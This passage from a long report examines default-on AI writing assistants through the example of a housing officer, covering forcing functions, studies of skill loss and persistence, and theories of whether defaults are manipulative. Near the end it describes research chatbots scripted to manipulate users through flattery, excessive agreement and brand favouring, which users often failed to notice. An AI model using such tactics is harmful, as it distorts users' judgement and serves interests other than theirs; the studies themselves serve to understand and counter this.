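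The researchers call this evidence of "AI colonialism". A reader can reject that description and still accept that the suggestions changed how people wrote. Convergence isn't always bad. Tenants might prefer clear, consistent letters to ones that vary with whoever is on duty, but the same pressure would be harder to defend in a personal message or a job application.

This experiment compared writing with AI suggestions to writing without AI. If the Indian participants had requested a complete draft from the same model, the text might have been just as Western, or more so. The default matters here because it brings the model's style to people who would otherwise have written every word themselves.

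### Making people think first

Since warnings do so little, some designers use cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and require the user to reason before going on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. Medicine also uses rules that require a doctor to consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

A word processor could ask the officer to type the main point of her letter before it shows a draft, or it could show the draft at once and ask her a question about it before she can keep it. Only the first design addresses anchoring, because in the second she has already read the draft when the question appears. The second may still help her catch a mistake.

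Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating and complex, which gives a vendor that wants happy users a reason to leave them out.

Ghosh and colleagues tested gentler questions in AI-assisted writing. They had 214 people complete five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. In each task, participants clicked a button for help and received the AI's plan and a draft based on it. They rated whether the output was ready to use, did the activity assigned to their group, then rated the output again and wrote feedback. In three of the tasks, the researchers had planted a mistake in the plan, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

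One group of 60 only pressed "Proceed". A second group of 45 had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A third group of 50 chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The fourth group of 59 answered both kinds of question.

People who were asked about assumptions missed the fewest planted mistakes, and people who were asked what would happen if a step changed missed the most, a statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance, but none of the three groups that got questions missed significantly fewer mistakes than the people who just pressed "Proceed".

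A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. Taken at face value, it shows that questions about assumptions made accurate feedback less likely than pressing "Proceed" did, with an odds ratio of 0.45. If half the feedback in the "Proceed" group had been accurate, about 31% would have been accurate in the assumptions group.

But the second analysis ranks the four groups in the reverse order of the raw results, although the paper describes the two as consistent. The planted mistakes also lowered accuracy in the raw results but raised it in the second analysis. That analysis may have counted inaccurate feedback, rather than accurate feedback as the paper reports. If so, the questions about assumptions helped by a useful amount. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak support for either conclusion.

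The questions didn't noticeably raise the overall mental load of the tasks. Participants found the combined questions the most helpful, though the questions did not clearly help them detect more mistakes. In separate interviews with 12 people, seven said the version without questions was the least useful, while one complained that imagining changes to the plan "interrupted my thought process". So people don't always dislike having to think, but their opinion of a forcing function doesn't reliably show whether it works.

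Ghosh and colleagues do not report how long the questions took. A 30-second question about each letter would add 20 minutes to the officer's work over 40 letters. That would be a small part of the time saved if each draft saved her nine minutes, but half of it if each draft saved her one. It would make more sense to ask only about letters where a mistake could do harm, such as those that set a deadline or refuse a repair.

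A simpler remedy is to offer a draft instead of writing one automatically. The word processor could show a small "Draft this letter?" button and ask for a few words about what the letter should say. The officer would see that help was available, which matters because some participants in the Australian trial forgot that Copilot was there. She would also have to decide some of what the letter should say before she read the AI's version. None of these experiments compared such a button with automatic drafting, so its advantage is plausible but unproven.

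### What would change if she had to ask

Comparing the officer's assistant with a version that produces the same drafts, but only when she clicks for one, would separate the effects of the default from those of AI help in general.

Most of the interruption would disappear if the AI helped only on request. A few students using Pu and colleagues' on-request version triggered the AI by accident while writing comments in their code, but they still rated it far less disruptive than the other versions. If the officer asked for help with ten letters out of 40, she would see only ten drafts, so any slant in the other 30 could not affect her. She would probably be less anchored too, at least when her request required her to think about the letter, though none of these studies measured that.

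If AI drafts appeared only on request, a user would still overlook some of their mistakes. Everyone in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment clicked for help, and many still approved flawed work. The drafts would also have the same style and slant, and keeping one would still be easier than writing a letter. These problems come from the quality of the AI's output and the effort of checking it. A default can make them more common by showing people more drafts, but turning it off won't make any single draft safer.

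She would also lose something if the assistant waited for a request. It couldn't remind her of the date she forgot, and she might not ask for help with the letter where she needs it most. So the best setting may depend on the kind of help. A short note about a missing date interrupts her briefly and leaves the writing to her, so it makes a better default than three finished paragraphs.

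## Do people become less able to work without the assistant?

People who get ready-made answers from an AI system while learning something tend to do worse when they later work alone. There is much less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already had, and the two main studies, both of doctors, had conflicting results. People also seem to give up sooner just after losing access to AI, though researchers have shown this only in sessions of about 15 minutes.

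### Taking the help away

In the most informative experiments, researchers give one group help, withdraw it, and compare that group's unaided work with the work of people who never had help. The second group is essential. If the housing officer writes more slowly on a day when her assistant is down, that shows it was saving her time, but not that it has made her worse at writing without it. To show that, researchers would have to know how fast she would write if she had never used it.

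Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, mention two studies of how people performed with AI and then without it. In one, AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a performance review, but they did no better on later tasks without it. In the other, consultants with no technical background could do data science with AI but lost that ability when they no longer had it. Neither result shows that people became worse than they were at the start, though both are easy to misread that way.

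Withdrawing the assistant can reveal several kinds of harm. A trainee may never have learned to write a letter refusing a repair, because the assistant has always written it. An officer who has written such letters for ten years may have become worse at it, or she may write as well as ever but put the letter off until the assistant is working again. Researchers need to know how good people were beforehand to detect a lost skill, and they need to record whether people tried, as well as whether they succeeded, to detect reluctance.

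### Failing to learn

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions covering some 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and a second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers and gave students hints instead of the answer.

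An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students did 48% better during practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor. But when they later had to work without AI, the GPT Base students got grades 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues explain that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

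Shen and Tamkin ran a similar test on adults. They asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The difference is fairly large (*d* = 0.74). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

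The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People working without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught the group without AI how the library works.

People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

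| What people did with the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
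| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows did about as well as people without AI, or better, so using an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn Trio. Effort alone didn't help, since people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

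Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with autocomplete or with agents that do the whole task, because people no longer have to compose a question. Some participants spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewording what they wanted to ask, which probably helped them understand the task. The officer's assistant removes that step by drafting before she asks for anything. The prediction is reasonable, but they tested only a chat assistant.

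AI can also help people learn. Some hospitals use it during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to point out possible growths to the doctor. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with such a system. The sample is very small, but it is plausible that pointing out growths teaches trainees what to look for in a way that handing them a finished solution does not.

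### Losing a skill

The main evidence that experienced people lose skills also comes from colonoscopy, which is a useful comparison for default assistance because the system points things out unprompted.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They looked only at procedures that doctors did without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, though Bengio and colleagues describe this as a drop of 6%. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so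 they had almost certainly already learned the skill.

Whether AI caused the drop is less certain. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, and differences in patients or season may have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may just have been busier. The drop was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. One would expect that pattern if some of those centres' starting rates had been high by chance.

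A newer study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the rates before and after AI were almost the same. The six experienced doctors' rates stayed about the same, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

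These results are only partly reassuring. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they paid little attention to it and never came to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still gaining practice, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced group is also wide enough to include a drop of about five points. Both studies are consistent with a small loss of skill, but not with a loss as large as the Polish one in every hospital.

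*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is better known but less informative. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, and found the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 people returned for a final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT had to write alone and those who had written alone got ChatGPT. Liu, Christian and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026).

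A bigger problem is that Kosmyna and colleagues interpret their results as an accumulating "cognitive debt", which suggests lasting harm. Someone who gets help with an essay does less of the work, so we would expect less brain activity at the time, just as a person using a calculator presumably does less mental arithmetic. To show a debt, one would have to show that people write worse essays later, and 18 people are too few to establish that.

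### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people's willingness to work without the assistant as well as their ability. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, who solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each fraction problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone.

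People could skip any problem, and a wrong answer cost them nothing. The researchers therefore treat a skip as a decision not to try.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Problems skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% (*d* = 0.45) | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% (*d* = 0.20) | 10% / 7% |
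| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% (*d* = 0.42) | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test if they had AI. The second experiment tested people before anyone had help, and the effect on problems solved fell by more than half. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

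As with the programmers, much seems to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. But people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without access to it. Neither of those groups got help, so the gap between them must come from chance or from differences between people who turn help down and people who don't. The same could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

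A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget fractions, so the lower scores more likely come from missed practice and less effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that after seeing problems solved in seconds, people become less patient with the time problems normally take. They also think that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. If so, the effect could compound, because each task handed to the assistant would make the next one feel more tiresome to do alone.

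People may instead have tried less because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, and their pay was the same whether they tried or not. The officer can't skip a letter as easily, because the tenant is waiting for it. The researchers also tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

Researchers can't easily be sure that people in such experiments work unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials on one online platform, about 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. They solved this by moving to another platform and recording screens. Liu, Christian and colleagues asked their participants not to use other AI. If some ignored the request, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on which group cheated more.

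### What people say about themselves

Surveys cover longer periods of ordinary use, but they rely on people's own judgement. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, especially when they were confident in it. This is evidence that they offloaded some of their thinking, but it doesn't show whether they could still think critically when they had to.

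Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. They typically used them several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Yet even these 74 tended to disagree with the statements on psychologists' questionnaires for measuring AI dependence.

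The questionnaires borrow heavily from research on addiction and include questions such as whether people feel anxious without a chatbot or could not bear to lose it. Few of the young adults felt that way. They described something closer to the ordinary dependence the officer might develop. One could no longer start a project without brainstorming with AI. Another, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. An employer who used one of these questionnaires to check on staff could easily miss both problems.

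In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. Nearly all said that AI makes people dependent but denied that it had happened to them. One said that colleagues had become "hostage to a prompt", but that he used AI only to get explanations and to learn. Two were exceptions, one of whom said that with AI he was "capable of anything", "but without it, no".

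The developers who denied being dependent may be right. Most said they used AI only for work they knew how to check, and several deliberately practised without it. But they were new to their careers and were talking about their competence to an interviewer, often one they had met through personal contacts. Admitting dependence is easier in an online questionnaire, which may be one reason so many more of the young Americans admitted it.

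People can probably judge their reluctance to work without the assistant more accurately than they can judge their skill. The officer knows whether she dreads writing a letter without it, but she may not know whether her letters have got worse. Similarly, the civil servants in the British trial may not have known how much time Copilot saved them.

### When losing a skill is worth it

Some of this loss may be worth accepting. Suppose the assistant saves the officer five minutes on each of 40 letters a week, or about 800 minutes a month. Suppose too that, through lack of practice, she comes to need 20 minutes to write a letter alone instead of ten. If the service fails for one day a month and she has eight letters to write that day, she loses 80 minutes. On these figures, it would make little sense for her to spend much time keeping in practice.

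The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a similar argument about programmers. In a reply to Shen and Tamkin, Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but says that engineers "are paid to ship, not to learn". He adds that people who work faster do more tasks, so they may learn more overall. If *l* is how much they learn from each task compared with someone working alone, and *n* is how many tasks they do compared with that person, they come out ahead when:

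*l* × *n* > 1

Goedecke imagines that people learn 75% as much from each task with AI, so they need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. His figure roughly matches the quiz scores, which were 50% with AI and 67% without. But the AI group was only about 10% faster. The four people who had the AI write everything would have needed to do about 70% more tasks to catch up, and they worked fast enough to do only about 18% more. Goedecke objects that half the AI group slowed themselves down by retyping code, and that the model they used, GPT-4o, was already old. Today's agents can save far more time, but they also leave people with less to do in each task, so learning per task (*l*) may fall as the number of tasks (*n*) rises. Goedecke also suspects that nothing can replace working through code by hand.

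People also gain new abilities. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Doing familiar work faster was the most common theme (45%), but 36.9% described work that had been beyond them. These results may be skewed, because the question invited positive answers and Microsoft sells AI assistants. Even so, a developer who has forgotten some syntax but can now build things she couldn't before may be better off.

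Losing a skill is a worse trade when the person needs it to check the AI. The officer's 800 minutes don't account for the tenant who is wrongly refused because the officer no longer notices a bad argument. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind at finding faults, the skill they would need to supervise an assistant. This objection should weaken as AI makes fewer mistakes, but it won't disappear as long as the officer is answerable for the letter.

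Beginners are also in a different position because they give up a skill before they know what it is worth. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which employers increasingly want junior developers who can judge code, but juniors now hand to AI much of the writing that used to teach people to do so. Liu, Christian and colleagues make the same point about children, who will struggle with algebra if they never master fractions, whereas an adult can leave fractions to a machine.

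It also matters who gets the time saved. Goedecke suggests that engineers might one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their own code so that their skills don't fade. That would be sensible if employers allowed it. If the council fills the officer's extra 800 minutes with more letters, it benefits while she loses a skill she may need for her next job.

None of this justifies making people work without AI for their own good. Bengio and colleagues point out that people often delegate work because it is convenient, and that forcing them to do it alone would take away some of that benefit. If the officer understands what she is giving up and still prefers the drafts, her choice is reasonable. But the drafts save her time from the first day, while any loss of skill may take months to notice.

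### What use can tell us about defaults

None of these studies randomised whether an assistant was on by default. The experiments gave some people access to AI, and Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' work before and after it arrived. The young adults and junior developers were describing tools that they had mostly chosen to open. The results therefore concern what use can do to people. To blame a default for the same harm, one also has to know how much use it adds:

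average loss caused by the default = extra share of people who rely on the assistant because of it × loss for each of them

Suppose that turning on automatic drafting by default leads an extra 20% of staff to rely on it, and that this reliance lowers each of their scores on a test of unaided writing by six percentage points. The average score across all staff would fall by 1.2 points. If the default added no regular users, it would cause no loss, even if heavy use were very harmful.

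The loss per person may also differ. People who use an assistant only because it was already on may use it lightly, as most Copilot licence holders did, and lose very little. Or they may use it in the worst way for learning, by keeping finished text they never had to think about. The existing studies don't show which is more likely.

Bastani and colleagues come closest to testing a setting that a provider would choose. They set each AI tutor to give either answers or hints, and that choice largely determined whether students did worse on their own afterwards. So how an assistant responds can greatly affect what people learn, even among people who all have one. The experiment doesn't show whether an assistant should start by itself, because none of the students had one that did.

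A vendor could apply the lesson to a trainee at the council by making the assistant ask what the letter needs to say before it offers a draft. This would protect the trainee's learning, but it could waste the time of an experienced officer who has 40 letters to send and already knows how to write them. Office suites often give both of them the same default.

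## When is a default manipulative?

Under most theories of manipulation, an AI assistant that runs only when the user clicks a button is harmless, and one that a vendor deliberately turns back on after a user has switched it off is manipulative. The theories differ on assistants that draft without being asked. Whether those are manipulative depends on how easily people can refuse and on what the vendor expects them to overlook.

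Manipulation is a separate question from harm. A default could trick the housing officer into using an assistant that improves her letters, or it could openly offer her one that makes them worse.

Three versions of a user's assistant make the theories easier to compare. The silent button is a toolbar button that does nothing until she clicks it. The unrequested draft is grey text that appears whenever she opens a letter. The returning assistant is one she switched off in March and finds on again after an April update.

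### Rival accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting the choice. Nutrition labels don't meet this definition because they help people think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is "plausibly manipulative" because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. Susser and colleagues add that a benefit to customers might still justify it.

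Some familiar kinds of manipulation aren't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager is doing and why. Susser and colleagues would reply that open tempting or guilt-tripping is at most a failed attempt at manipulation, since people who can see an influence can take it into account. That reply doesn't seem to fit nagging, which often works on people who see it clearly.

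Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, drops the requirement that the influence be hidden. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, so manipulation comes in degrees. He accepts that "sufficiently" is vague so that the definition doesn't cover every cheerful tone of voice.

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that manipulators try to lead people into mistakes by making their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs should be true, and people should pay most attention to what matters most. A 2025 version of this account adds another kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement, like the parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is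 not yet clear whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

Other philosophers count pressure itself as manipulation when it falls short of coercion. One of their examples is a patient who isn't convinced by a prescription but takes the medicine to avoid upsetting the doctor.

Applied to the officer, the accounts give roughly these results.

| Account | Silent button | Unrequested draft | Returning assistant |
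|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative if the vendor has given it a slant she can't easily detect | Manipulative if the vendor counts on her not noticing |
| Too little appeal to deliberation | Not manipulative | Depends on how easily she can turn it off | Manipulative, because it overrides a decision she has already made |
| Induced mistake | Manipulative only if the vendor placed it to attract accidental clicks | Manipulative if the vendor wants her to take it for the council's advice | Manipulative if it wears her down until she gives in against her own judgement |
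| Pressure | Not manipulative | Mild pressure at most | Manipulative, as a kind of nagging |

The unrequested draft is hard to classify because the officer can see the text but not all of its effects on her. Like the people in the autocomplete experiments, she could miss both a bias in the suggestions and a change in her own views. A vendor that deliberately slanted its drafts would be manipulating people even though they could read every word.

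Sunstein accepts that defaults work partly through inertia, which doesn't prompt people to deliberate, but concludes that a default isn't manipulative if whoever sets it hides nothing. He points out that people do reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy. This defence covers an AI draft with an "off" switch beside it, but it is much weaker when the switch is four menus down.

The returning assistant may not count as a nudge, because Sunstein (2024) holds that a nudge must let people go their own way, and the officer had already chosen to do without the assistant. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of a later book, Sunstein uses the phrase "easy in, hard out" for services that people can join easily but struggle to leave, and calls this "manipulation on steroids".

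The ride-hailing company Uber once lined up each driver's next trip automatically. Drivers could turn this off, but it came back on after breaks. The default made stopping harder than carrying on, even though drivers could see what was happening, so defining manipulation as hidden influence fits this case badly.

Susser and colleagues and Sunstein hold that manipulation must be intentional, so if a programming error in the April update reset the officer's choice, nobody manipulated her. The philosopher Michael Klenk has a broader definition, under which someone can manipulate by not caring whether an influence gives people good reasons. On that view, a vendor that never checks whether its updates preserve users' refusals could be manipulating them through neglect. A vendor could also create dependence without manipulating anyone under the stricter definition.

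Users and administrators don't need to settle this dispute. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. With default assistants, the features usually in question are concealment, reliance on people's inertia, and repeated pressure on people who have already said no.

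### "No default is neutral"

Since leaving an assistant off is a default too, vendors can object that switching it on is no more manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

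The comparison is imperfect because Jones could have kept still, whereas a vendor that knows how defaults work chooses deliberately whichever way it sets the switch. But the story does show that a vendor needs a reason for its particular choice, beyond the fact that it had to choose something. The objection also has limits, because a vendor must decide how an assistant starts but doesn't have to bring it back after a user refuses it, or hide the "off" switch.

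The vendor's reason for setting a default matters because the vendor usually gains when users choose one option over another. Sunstein argues that the case against manipulation is stronger when the influencer is self-interested and when the influence bypasses people's deliberation. Manipulation is itself grounds for suspicion, because someone acting in the chooser's interests could normally try persuasion.

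A company's self-interest is weak evidence that a default is manipulative, since every company wants people to use what it sells. Sunstein suggests that in a healthy market, competition limits how much harm a slightly manipulative advertisement can do. But competition protects the officer only if the council, which chooses her software, notices the problem and cares enough to change suppliers.

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, there is still a moral reason to avoid manipulation, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it when no better method is available. A software vendor can rarely justify manipulation this way, however useful its assistant is, because it can almost always ask users instead.

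### Better off by whose judgement?

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges with two tests. One is the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In its simplest form, it forbids a government from choosing a policy it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens.

The principle rules out fewer company defaults than one might hope. Microsoft, for example, has already publicly defended its floating Copilot button. A company can pass the test by publishing only its most attractive reason. A stricter version would require the vendor to be willing to print all its reasons beside the button, including any usage target the button was meant to meet.

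The other test is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The simplest cases in Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) involve people who already know what they want. Edna, a professor, has always meant to join her university's pension plan but hasn't got round to it, and she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Other people want help with self-control, such as a smoker who has tried to quit and welcomes a frightening warning on the packet.

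The test works less well when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines that Mary's employer can enrol her in either a cheap Bronze health plan or a more expensive Gold plan with wider cover. Mary will be content with whichever plan the employer chooses, and will approve of the choice afterwards.

The officer may be more like Mary than Edna, since she might come to prefer whichever way of working she had been given. In *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, Lemken (2021) reviewed 61 studies and found a few in which a default's effect lasted after the original conditions returned. Lemken concludes that defaults can influence people's underlying preferences as well as their immediate choices. If so, a vendor can't justify a default just by showing that most people who have used it are satisfied.

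A default still fails the test if people dislike it even after getting used to it. When several defaults would pass, Sunstein suggests either measuring people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they have to choose for themselves.

The council could follow that advice by letting some officers work both ways for a few weeks, telling them what is known about the effects on skill, then asking them to choose with no default set. It might find that experienced officers mostly want drafts and trainees mostly don't, and set a different default for each group. The trial would take time, and a few weeks is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill, so even these officers would be only partly informed when they chose.

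Choosing the default that most people prefer can also be a mistake. Suppose automatic drafts would save 60 of 100 officers a minute on each letter, while the interruption would lose the other 40 two minutes. Most officers would vote for the drafts. But each time all 100 wrote a letter, the drafts would save 60 minutes and waste 80. Giving the 40 an easy way to turn the drafts off would remove most of that loss.

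### People who would never switch it on

A stronger objection is that leaving assistants off denies help to people like Edna, who would benefit but never get round to asking for it. The Australian officials who forgot Copilot was there may have been among them.

Active choice is the obvious reply, because it shows everyone the option without deciding for them. Lemken finds that forcing people to choose can ease worries about both their autonomy and their welfare. But it may still leave out some people who would benefit. In the studies Lemken reviewed that compared active choice, opt-in and opt-out, people who had to choose tended to behave more like those who had to opt in than like those who had to opt out. The organ-donation experiment described earlier found the opposite, so a vendor can't assume that asking will produce either result.

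People also can't judge an assistant well before they have tried it, as the Bing experiment showed for search engines. The objection is therefore strong against an assistant that stays off and hidden forever, but much weaker against a visible button or a short trial that ends by asking whether to continue and stops if the person doesn't answer.

The officer doesn't need grey text on every letter to learn that help exists. She can benefit from an assistant that makes no suggestions until she wants them, whereas Edna's university had to enroll her in the pension plan to help her, because Edna benefits only if money goes in.

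### Does disclosure cure the fault?

Telling people about a default makes its influence less hidden but does not necessarily remove it. In an experiment published in 2015, the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say, on a form with answers already selected. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

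The wider evidence agrees. Lemken's review concludes that defaults are about as effective when people know about them as when they don't.

Defenders of nudging find this reassuring because it means defaults don't depend on deceit. But it also means a notice may not protect users. A vendor could announce that it had switched on drafting to increase usage and still lose few users. It would no longer be hiding anything, so on Susser and colleagues' account the default may no longer be manipulative, even though people behave as they did before.

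Sunstein therefore treats transparency as generally necessary but not enough. If a cinema chain announced that its previews contained subliminal advertisements, the audience could still object, because knowing about the advertisements wouldn't help them resist. An announced default differs because people can change it, and disclosure is much more useful when people also have a way to refuse.

Being open about a default can also provoke people. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox describe a backlash in the Netherlands after parliament passed a bill that would make people organ donors unless they opted out. People registered as non-donors at a higher rate, but the rate fell back to its earlier level over the following months. This suggests that anger at a default may fade while the default remains, so a vendor that ignores complaints for long enough may see them stop.

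### Noticing manipulation by a chatbot

An assistant can also steer people through what it writes, and users often fail to notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people read 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply. They readily noticed false claims of authority, commercial bias, intrusive questions and an overconfident tone. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

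Participants had a neutral reply for comparison, which probably made the manipulation easier to notice than it would be at work. Most resisted wording they thought deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. It is hard to call someone who knowingly enjoys a flattering assistant the victim of a hidden influence, though the flattery may still make their judgement worse.

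*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could help people resist manipulation. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring certain brands. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative. A control group got no help. In the other four groups, a cartoon dog taught people about the tactics beforehand or warned them when its software detected one. Two of these four groups also had to respond to the dog's prompts.

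Four in five participants flagged nothing. The control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% among people who got simple warnings at the moment of manipulation. People who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of those rates. Teaching people beforehand had no clear effect.

The simple warnings changed what people did without making them flag more messages or report greater awareness. Flattery and excessive agreement were especially hard to recognise. Participants flagged only 4% of the messages that used them and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with those messages. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to rank the warnings precisely. People may also sometimes have followed a recommendation because they liked it on its merits.

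These warnings may have worked better than those in the autocomplete experiments, which didn't reduce the shift in people's attitudes, because they pointed to a particular message as people were reading it. The autocomplete warnings came before or after writing and concerned the AI's bias in general. It may also be easier to stop someone from taking a recommendation than to stop an argument from affecting their opinion. Brief labels aren't reliable even when well timed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that they were being steered towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect.

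So the officer can't protect herself just by staying alert, and whoever designs the assistant has to take on most of that work.

### Six norms and what they cost

These arguments support a few norms for default assistants. Each norm has drawbacks, sometimes for users.

| Norm | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is as easy as accepting | Otherwise people may stay because leaving is too much trouble | Some people will refuse after one bad draft and miss later benefits |
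| A refusal lasts | Asking again and again wears down people who have already decided | People may not hear about a much better version |
| Existing functions stay usable | Taking away older features punishes people for refusing AI | The vendor has to build and maintain separate controls |
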